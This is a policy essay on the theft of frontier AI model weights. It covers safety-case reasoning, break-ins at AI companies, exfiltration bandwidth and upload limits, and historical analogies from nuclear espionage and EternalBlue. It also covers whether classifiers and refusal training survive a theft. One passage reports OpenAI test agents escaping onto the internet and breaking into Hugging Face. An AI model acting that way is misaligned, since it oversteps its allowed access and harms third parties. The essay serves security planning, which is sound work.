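These arguments all concern marginal risk, because they compare a stolen model with what people could use anyway. That comparison makes sense for a single decision. If a model is already free to download, securing another with the same abilities protects nobody from those abilities. The same reasoning underlies the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice for models less capable than one that people can already download.

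The reasoning fails when every developer relies on it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and weak security, and the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent if thieves obtain at least one of the models. Each company can argue that its own model adds no risk, because thieves will get one of the other two. Each is right if the others do lose their models, but together they have created the whole 1 percent risk, which would have been zero if all three had kept their weights secure.

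The same thing can happen gradually. A rule might let each new model raise the risk from models people can already obtain by up to a tenth. If that risk starts at 0.1 percent, the first model can add 0.01 percentage points. Once that model is available, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each model adds the full tenth, the total is 0.26 percent after ten models and 0.67 percent after twenty, although no single model adds more than about 0.06 points. The total passes the 0.1 percent threshold with the first model, even though every safety case meets the rule.

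The estimate of added harm depends heavily on which other models are in the baseline. The baseline should include models that people can already download, because their release can't be undone, but not competitors' models that might be stolen, because the chance of theft depends partly on how much security companies decide to pay for. Google's policy makes the mistake of counting models that might be stolen when it lets the company settle for the security that others give similar models.

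A safety case can avoid this by giving both the total risk after a theft and the marginal risk, measured only against models that are already public. A company deciding whether to secure a model whose abilities are widely available may reasonably give more weight to the marginal risk. A regulator needs the total because its rules apply to all developers.

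## How likely theft is, and whether it would be noticed

The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found none up to December 2025. In the security incidents that came to light at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, outsiders reached accounts, code and a restricted model, but nobody has reported that they copied a weight file. How strongly this record suggests that theft is unlikely depends on how hard thieves have tried, and on whether a developer would notice a successful theft and disclose it.

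### Leaks and break-ins so far

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came from people who had a copy with the developer's permission. Meta had sent LLaMA to selected researchers in February 2023. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared on a public website, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both cases are good evidence that a leaked model spreads fast and stays available, but poor evidence about break-ins, because nobody had to get past the developer's defences.

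In the known break-ins at AI companies, attackers have reached things other than model weights. In April 2023 a hacker got into a discussion forum for OpenAI's employees, according to New York Times reporting cited by TheBlaze. In May 2026 attackers tampered with a widely used open-source library and through it reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to ARY News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), they took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property.

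Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders, from the day the company announced it in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account of a private online group, one of whose members worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using details from an earlier leak at another company, and was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the group had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut off that access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems.

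David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had gained access to Mythos Preview, China must have done so already. That is a guess, and it is about access to the model, not theft of its weights. He had better grounds for observing that about 40 companies had permission to use the model, so thousands of people could probably reach it. Any of them could have given an attacker access.

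The most informative case is the break-in at OpenAI that three researchers from the security company Hacktron began on 23 July 2026 to find and report flaws. Starting from a public help forum, they took over employees' accounts and reached the company's private code repository in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had been there, and stopped without examining the source code. Neither article mentions model weights.

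| Incident | What outsiders reached | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2023 | An employee discussion forum | Press reports more than a year later |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview through a contractor | A press report after two weeks |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Two employee devices and some credentials | OpenAI announced it within days |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Employee accounts and the private code repository | The researchers published it in September |

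A thief who had reached the code repository, as Hacktron did, would still have had to defeat whatever separate controls protect the weights. But the researchers used far fewer resources than the ten experienced professionals working for several months that RAND assumes for an SL3 attacker. They also had help from AI. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that one Claude model found a flaw but could not build a reliable attack on the forum, and that a newer model enabled the team to build one overnight. RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024 by people, time and money. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, a company whose defences stay the same will stop fewer attackers each year.

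### Outside ratings of the companies' defences

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal, Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the report. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

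Anthropic objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to treat the rating as approximate, but it does not show that the rating is too low. Outside reviewers can miss secret defences, but they can also miss a forgotten copy of the weights or a disabled control. RAND and Anthropic hardly disagree about the most capable states, since Anthropic also leaves them out of its standard. The rating of "just below" SL3 matters more for a safety case, because a company that falls short of SL3 cannot simply assume that it would stop a well-organised criminal group. Both the conditional version of assuming theft and Anthropic's own estimate depend on stopping such groups.

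A security level also doesn't measure how often anyone attacks. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. The attacker in RAND's security level 4 (SL4) spends up to $10 million. If a state valued a set of weights at $200 million, a $10 million operation to steal them would break even with a 5 percent chance of success. Diplomatic consequences might still deter the state, and the weights are worth less if it can download a similar model within months.

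Leading AI companies now hold secrets other than model weights that states want. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by these companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Faisal. A spy agency might break in to steal those discoveries and copy the weights too.

### How the size of the weights helps the defender

Leading models are large enough that a thief may need a long time to copy one over a network. File sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the time needed to copy S bytes at r bits per second is

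t = 8S / r.

Copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The second row below uses the size of Kimi K3.

| Size of the weights | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| 2.8 terabytes | 2.6 days | 26 days | 259 days |

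Many home internet connections reach 100 megabits per second, and links between data centres are far faster, so the size of the weights protects them only where the developer deliberately limits how fast data can leave. In *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, Greenblatt (2024) suggested such limits for models capable enough that their weights must not leave the developer's control.

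Such a limit is harder to set for a public service, because the service has to send the model's answers to users. How much harder depends on whether the developer limits the whole service or each server. In the earlier rough estimate, a pair of servers produced 10,000 tokens per second, which is about 40 kilobytes of text. If the developer limits each pair to that rate, a thief who controls one pair would need 289 days to send out a terabyte, and a thief who controls a hundred pairs would need about three days. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 pairs, which together would send out a terabyte of text every 83 minutes. A single limit for the whole service would therefore protect very little, while limits on individual servers would protect a lot unless an intruder controlled many of them.

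Research on compressing models could shorten all of these times, particularly for a thief who will accept a slightly worse copy. Other researchers are developing ways to detect weights leaving a data centre hidden in ordinary traffic.

Transfer limits do nothing about an employee who can carry a storage device out of the building, or a partner company that already has a copy. They also only slow down a patient thief, though the extra weeks are valuable if someone at the company is likely to notice the theft in that time.

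### How long intruders go unnoticed

Past espionage gives some idea of how patient states can be. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a study of APT1, its name for a Chinese military hacking unit. The unit had taken 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, an average of about 2 megabits per second. The stolen data was more than twice the size of Kimi K3. The unit kept access to a victim's network for about a year on average, and for nearly five years in the longest case.

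More recent victims were not much faster at detecting intrusions. Russian intelligence officers broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2019 and used its updates to reach government departments and large companies, but nobody raised the alarm until December 2020. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. All of these figures come from intrusions that were eventually found, and undiscovered ones may have lasted longer.

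AI companies have some advantages over these victims, because they keep their weights in relatively few places and can set an alarm on any large transfer. But unusual activity can still continue for days, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that the company was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's investigation that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data, and only afterwards learned that its own agents were responsible.

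Reports conflict on who noticed the attack first. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relates that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters OpenAI did not notice until after somebody had notified the FBI. An earlier Fortune story (21 July 2026) reported that OpenAI had detected the attack itself, although Hugging Face had already contained it by then. In both accounts, the agents had days to work. In the nine days from 8 to 17 July, a thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy almost 10 terabytes, enough for three models the size of Kimi K3. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could copy less than a tenth of a terabyte.

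The comparison is imperfect because the agents were not moving weights, and a company may watch its weight store much more closely than its test systems. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring. Still, a developer that relies on transfer limits needs evidence of how quickly its staff react to an alarm, and could get some by staging a slow theft of a dummy file.

### What the lack of known cases is worth

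A developer that notices a theft may keep quiet about it. TheBlaze reports that OpenAI's executives decided not to disclose the 2023 break-in because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The same reasoning could apply to a theft of weights, since they are not customer information either. Developers may also keep quiet when AI systems escape their control. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that no law in force required companies to do so. It added that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others was not proof that they had had no such failures.

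A simple calculation shows how much secrecy weakens the record. Suppose that four leading developers each held valuable weights for three years, which makes twelve developer-years without a publicly known theft. Suppose also that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the yearly chance of theft per developer is 10 percent or 1 percent. If a fraction d of thefts become public, the chance of a clean record with a yearly chance p is

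(1 − p × d)^12.

| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of a clean record at 10% a year | Chance of a clean record at 1% a year | Probability that the rate is 10%, given the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 89% | 24% |
| Half | 54% | 94% | 36% |
| One in five | 78% | 98% | 45% |

The clean record would be substantial evidence for the lower rate if every theft became public. If only one in five does, the record lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to just 45. The share that becomes public is unknown and surely differs between thieves. Posting the weights online makes the theft public at once, so the record is fairly good evidence that such thefts have been rare. But an intelligence service that keeps its copy to itself leaves almost no public trace.

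The record is therefore more reassuring for a safety case about misuse by novices than for one about states. Even there it is not fully reassuring, because a copy that a state stole secretly in 2025 could still leak in 2027. The record also comes from years when models were less capable. A model that can automate AI research will attract attackers who may not have tried to steal a chatbot in 2023.

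### Forecasts and expert estimates

No published estimate gives a yearly chance of theft of model weights for a particular company. RAND's 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, comes closest in method, but its feasibility scores are based on experts' judgements and each describes a single operation. To turn a score into a yearly chance, a developer would also need to know how many attempts to expect and how often an attacker would combine several routes.

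Dean's workshop polls pointed to a theft by a state before 2030, and Aschenbrenner's claim about China came from a single unnamed expert. The people in both cases know the subject well, but nobody has a record of past thefts to check their judgement against.

Estimates like these can be compared with the worked example once the units match. Suppose that an expert gives a 90 percent chance that a state steals a model from at least one of four leading companies in the five years from 2025 to 2029. If the companies are equally likely victims and the thefts are independent, the yearly chance for each is

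1 − (1 − 0.9)^(1/20) = about 11 percent,

where 20 is the number of companies times the number of years. That is close to the 10 percent in the worked example. An expert who says 50 percent implies a yearly chance of about 3.4 percent. In the worked example, theft accounted for half of the total risk at about 1.6 percent a year, which corresponds to a 28 percent chance of at least one theft in the five years.

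Someone can therefore think theft unlikely and still conclude that it accounts for most of the risk in that example. The conversion may even understate the chance of theft at each company. A state that finds a way into one developer may use it on the others, and if thefts always hit all four at once, the 90 percent estimate would imply a yearly chance of 37 percent for each. The exact figures deserve little weight because the example's after-theft risk is invented.

 

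### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

A thief can also take the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Weights are a file, so a developer can store them in a few places, restrict access and measure how much data leaves. Insights are spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and the memories of staff. A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass one on, so insights lack the protection that a terabyte of weights gets from its size.

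Their study lists 44 ways to obtain the insights and five security levels that parallel those for weights. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification, separate networks and controls on insiders. At the top two, a company might have to work in isolated buildings and restrict remote work, travel and communication. The study leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify such restrictions.

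The known break-ins fit this pattern. Outsiders reached an employee forum in 2023 and a code repository in 2026, both places where a company keeps know-how, and there are no reports that they got near a weight file. Researchers who change employers also take what they remember with them, and no monitoring system records that as a theft.

Novices and most criminals could do little with stolen know-how because they cannot train a large model, but a state or a large rival company could use it to build one. That model would have none of the original developer's refusal training or other safeguards. It would also lack any capability limits, since the thief would choose the training data. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights can therefore make a stolen copy safer, but it does not prevent a well-resourced thief from building a model that has that knowledge.

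## What happened to other stolen technologies

No theft of a leading AI model's weights has been confirmed, so evidence about what happens after a theft has to come from other technologies. Spies and thieves have taken bomb designs, plans for industrial machinery and hacking tools, and historians know roughly how long each theft took to cause harm. The delay depended mainly on what else the thief needed to make the stolen technology work.

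### The plutonium bomb

Several people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the US Congress, describes his work in New York in 1944 on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until June 1946. The historian David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2018 (*David Holloway's Interview*) that Fuchs supplied a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets also learned of a problem with plutonium that was entirely new to them, because they had no samples to study.

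Ted Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, separately passed the bomb design to the Soviets. Having two sources made Soviet leaders more confident that the design was not American disinformation, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from this history. Altogether, spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Most of the work in those years had little to do with the design. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Americans had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and that uranium shortages and ruined heavy industry were among the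 main causes of Soviet delays. Problems with plutonium production also forced the Soviets to close their first reactor for a year.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. The 1951 congressional report says at least 18 months. Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which implies the spies saved them two to three years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, put the saving at one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Gordin has suggested that the Soviets may have saved no time at all, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, although they "surely saved much uncertainty".

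Some of the people who gave these estimates had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Its chief designer, Khariton, and his colleague Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*. Still, most of the estimates fall between six months and three years.

The theft also weakened the American attempt to control uranium. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so they could not have built the simpler uranium bomb by 1949. The stolen plutonium design let them build a bomb despite the shortage. Keeping advanced chips from a rival has a similar weakness, because a rival that stole a model's weights would not have to train the model.

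### Centrifuges, stolen and then sold

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in high-speed centrifuges. He visited the enrichment plant within a week, without official clearance, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate two advanced German centrifuge designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer considers the contacts even more important than the technology.

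Khan carried out the theft even though he was under suspicion. Dutch intelligence had started to monitor him soon after he took the job, and his employer moved him away from enrichment work two months before he left. American officials wanted to keep watching him, so they later persuaded the Dutch twice not to arrest him.

Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, 28 months after Khan left, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Around that time, Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, he had essentially turned his buying network into a selling network. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change completely.

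| Buyer | Approximate period | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1989 to 1995 | More than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, and bomb blueprints reportedly of Chinese origin |
| North Korea | 1997 to 2003, though the dates are very uncertain | Possibly discarded centrifuges, drawings and uranium gas |

In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

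This case bears on the argument that a state would keep stolen weights to itself. Pakistan's government says that Khan acted alone, which would mean that the state lost control of secrets its own leading scientist had stolen for it. Otherwise, the state took part in selling them. Either way, the designs began to reach other countries about 14 years after the theft. A safety case that relies on a state keeping its copy private therefore needs an estimate of how long that would last and a reason to believe that the state's own staff would not sell it.

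*Ringing In Proliferation*, a 2005 article by Alexander Montgomery, found that the buyers, Iran, North Korea and Libya, had been unable to cut their development times significantly. Montgomery points to their lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't easily write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that Iran had all the materials it needed to make centrifuges, but many of the machines became unbalanced and "turned to powder", and it took the engineers some time to trace the problem to their own technicians. The lack of tacit knowledge only delayed Iran, which was running thousands of centrifuges of the stolen type within a few years of Montgomery's article.

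### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is the closest case to a theft of weights, because it was software and anyone could copy it perfectly. It was code that took advantage of a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for five years. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, a former NSA employee told the Washington Post that the entire US Defense Department would have been vulnerable if a target had discovered the code and turned it against the United States. The NSA had therefore relied on keeping secret a tool that it knew would be dangerous in other hands.

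A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools, and tried to auction a set of them in 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix for the flaw EternalBlue exploited in March 2017. In April the group published the tools for anyone to download.

| Date in 2017 | Days since publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 0 | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools |
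| 25 April | 11 | More than 200,000 computers are reported to have DoublePulsar, a leaked back door, installed |
| 12 May | 28 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment, spreads around the world |
| 27 June | 74 | NotPetya, a program that destroys data, begins to spread |

The dates come from a running log by the security company mnemonic (2017). *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), by the security company Check Point, reports even wider use before WannaCry, with more than 400,000 infected computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry also reached 150 countries, according to *EternalBlue* by Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018).

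On the day of the leak, hackers warned of a "Microsoft apocalypse" (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks*). Late that night Microsoft said it had already fixed the flaws. The fix limited the damage, but two months after its release many computers still didn't have it. WannaCry also contained a mistake that NotPetya didn't. It checked for a certain web address before attacking, and a researcher stopped most of the outbreak by registering that address.

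The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. These attackers were skilled, but they did not need the NSA's skill in finding the flaw. Once the exploit was published, it was available to everyone at once, including states that might never have managed to steal it.

Stolen weights are worse than a stolen exploit in one respect. An exploit depends on a single flaw, so fixing that flaw makes every copy less useful, and there is no such fix for weights. But weights are harder to distribute and run. EternalBlue was small enough to send anywhere and ran on an ordinary computer, while a leading model takes up terabytes and needs expensive servers.

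Microsoft had a month to prepare the public because the NSA told it about the flaw before the leak. A developer that promptly reported a theft of weights could give software companies and health authorities similar time to prepare. The developer could count on this benefit in a safety case only if it would notice the theft and had committed to reporting it.

### Weapons that are hard to copy

Some thieves gain little from the technology they steal. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy the weapons of a leading military power. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced of its day. A century later, China struggled to upgrade its fighter jets to match American ones, even though spying and reverse engineering (taking a machine apart to learn how it was made) had become possible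 on a much larger scale.

Gilli and Gilli's explanation is that weapons have become far more complex. Stolen plans leave out much of what engineers learn while making thousands of parts work together, and a country that lacks the necessary industry has to build it first. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money. Many international relations scholars had assumed that countries which start late could catch up cheaply by using other people's research. In an interview, Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they predict on the basis of this argument that China will not be able to steal its way to military superiority.

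Research on biological weapons supports a similar view. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) draws on studies of past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, to reject the common belief that the knowledge needed to make such weapons is easy to pass on. Living organisms are unpredictable, and a written procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Management matters too. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, a scholarly discussion of her later book, secrecy and rigid planning led some Soviet scientists to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The Soviet Union still produced biological weapons, so these obstacles limit a large state's programme without necessarily stopping it.

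The obstacles may also be shrinking. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has made tacit knowledge somewhat less important in the life sciences, since people can now share much more than a written protocol. A capable AI model might reduce its importance further by helping a novice work out why an experiment failed. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, discusses whether AI will make these weapons much easier to develop or whether human expertise will remain the main bottleneck.

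A developer's safety case depends heavily on whether the model can teach practical skill. If it can't, and such skill remains scarce, a stolen model that scores well on written biology tests may add less risk than expected from its scores. If it can, stealing it gives small groups the skill whose absence held back earlier programmes.

### Locks that travel with the weapon

Nuclear weapons are a rare example of a technology whose safeguard stays with it if it is stolen. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside an American nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people it is meant to stop. The United States originally worried about its allies, because it kept some of its weapons on their territory.

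According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the United States has increasingly used permissive action links (PALs) to lock its nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. The earliest were mechanical combination locks. Two codes must be entered at almost the same time, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone, and the military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule. Engineers built the lock deep into the weapon to make it very hard to bypass.

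There is no public record of anyone stealing an American weapon that had a PAL, so the evidence that PALs would work comes from their design. Two features of the design are especially important. The code is not in the weapon, which means that a thief who has the whole object still lacks something essential. The thief also has only one weapon, or a few, and could ruin it by tampering. Someone who ruins a copy of stolen weights can simply start again with another. (How much tampering such safeguards can withstand is a question for experiments on models.)

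A PAL also leaves the plutonium or uranium in the weapon, so a thief with enough skill could take it out and build a cruder bomb. Refusal training is similar because the dangerous ability stays in the stolen model. A capability limit is more like leaving out the plutonium, because the stolen model lacks the dangerous ability.

### Where weights belong

The table below orders the cases by how much the thief needed besides the stolen technology. The entry for weights is a judgement, because there is no public example yet.

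| What the thief took | What else the thief needed | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue, after publication | An ordinary computer and some programming skill | Days |
| Model weights | Computing power and people who can run a large model | Probably days or weeks |
| Centrifuge designs | Suppliers, precision parts and trained technicians | 28 months |
| Plutonium bomb design | Uranium, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers | About four years |
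| Designs for advanced weapons | A large, experienced industry | Many years, if ever |

Model weights are among the easiest stolen technologies to use because the most difficult work, training the model, is already done. A thief who steals a centrifuge blueprint still has to build the centrifuge, whereas stolen weights are already a trained model. Someone who only wants to run the model has little need for the practical skill that the developer's engineers used to train it.

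However, an attacker who can run a stolen model must still use it to cause harm, and that second step depends on the kind of harm. In a cyberattack, the model's output can be a working program, so both steps are near the top of the table. A biological attack is closer to the centrifuge case, because the model provides only instructions, and the attacker still has to obtain materials and get a living organism to behave as intended. A safety case should therefore assume harm from cyberattacks within weeks of a public leak, but it can reasonably assume a longer delay for biological weapons if the developer has tested whether the model can teach laboratory skills.

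### What nuclear history suggests about AI

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* applies the Soviet case to AI most directly. It argues that spying will matter more if progress depends on a few abstract ideas, which are easy to pass on, and less if it depends mainly on building larger models with known methods. It also notes that the best researchers have a "taste" for promising problems, which spies can't easily steal. The essay predicts that nationalism, money and a belief in free software will motivate spies as communism motivated Fuchs and Hall.

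This argument applies to research ideas, but its conclusion is reversed for weights. The more progress depends on expensive training, the more a thief saves by stealing the finished weights.

The essay also explains why a gain of even two or three years can have lasting effects. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. Without the spies, the Korean War might have started later or not at all, though this is speculative.

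Gordin observes that after 1945 the Americans with the most access to secret information tended to predict the longest wait for a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate that it would probably take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. Several physicists with less access predicted about five years. None of the estimates explicitly allowed for Soviet spies. Developers could make the same mistake if they estimate a rival's progress from how hard their own model was to build.

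*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also draws on nuclear history. It warns of both conflict between great powers and the spread of AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists, which would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The Khan case supports the second concern, though his customers were governments, and even they struggled to use what they bought.

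Others doubt that the nuclear comparison is useful. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) emphasised that the two technologies differ fundamentally. States developed nuclear technology and controlled it tightly, while private companies drive most AI research for commercial reasons, and no international body governs AI. The participants also thought the two technologies have different risk profiles.

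These are good reasons not to copy nuclear treaties, but they don't make weight theft much less worrying. The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme with its own counterintelligence staff, and it still failed to stop Fuchs. A company that sells access to its model has to keep the weights running on many machines. The more serious problem with the analogy is that a bomb needs rare materials and large factories, which gave other countries time to respond to a theft. EternalBlue needed neither, so it is a better guide to how quickly a leaked model could spread.

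### The thefts nobody knows about

Even the best-studied case has gaps in its record. The 1951 congressional report named three project workers who had definitely passed atomic secrets to the Soviets: Fuchs, Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass. It left out Hall, whom American intelligence had identified from decrypted Soviet messages that it could not use in court. The public learned of his spying only in 1995. Oscar Seborer, an engineer who spied at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, was not publicly known as a spy until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

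Failed attempts are even easier to miss. In 1990 Khan apparently offered Iraq a bomb design, which Iraq turned down because it suspected a trap. Outsiders know this only because inspectors found an Iraqi memo in 1995. Thieves who gave up, or who stole something and could not use it, usually leave less evidence.

Because of this selection bias, famous cases make theft look rarer than it is and make stolen technologies look more likely to spread than they are. Suppose that thieves steal 20 technologies, publish or sell 10 of them and keep the other 10 secret. If the public learns of every theft in the first group but only one in five in the second, it will know of 12 thefts. The stolen technology spread in 10 of those 12 cases, or 83 percent, but in only 50 percent of all 20.

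The five cases can help developers plan what to do after a theft, because they show how quickly different kinds of technology cause harm and what slowed that harm. They are poor evidence for the chance of theft that a developer enters in its safety case. To estimate that chance, a developer can use its own record of theft attempts that its security staff have stopped, a source that historians lack and that would at least include failed attempts.

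## What refusal training and server-side safeguards are worth after a theft

Server-side safeguards run on the developer's computers, so a stolen copy of the weights works without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of open-weight models can trivially disable any filter that a developer releases alongside the weights. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its value after a theft depends on how hard it is to undo.

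### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The models differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement describes Fable 5's new safeguards as classifiers, "separate AI systems" that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they find one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

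| Version | Server-side safeguards | Refusal training | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All | Yes | The public |
| Fable 5 for biology | Cybersecurity classifiers stay on, biology and chemistry classifiers are off | Yes | Selected researchers (planned at launch) |
| Mythos 5 | Cybersecurity classifiers are off | Yes | Vetted partners |
| "Helpful-only" test version | Off | Removed | Anthropic's testers |

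The configurations in the first three rows share the same weights. According to Anthropic, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never trigger the classifiers, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5. The extra answers available to a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore be a small share of the total, but they would include the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes two configurations of one model.

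The classifiers seem to work well on Anthropic's servers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. This is good evidence for a safety case about customers, but it is irrelevant to a stolen copy. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The company does not think such states are prioritising this, and it considers the risk no higher than for other models on the market.

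### What tests without the safeguards have found

Developers and governments often test models with server-side safeguards switched off, and the results are a good guide to the capabilities a thief would have on the first day. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with leading American closed models whose safeguards the testers had disabled.

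| Test | Best American models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack on a company network (32 steps) | 28.5 steps on average | 17 steps on average |
| Exploiting 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Full control in 20 cases on average | Full control in none |

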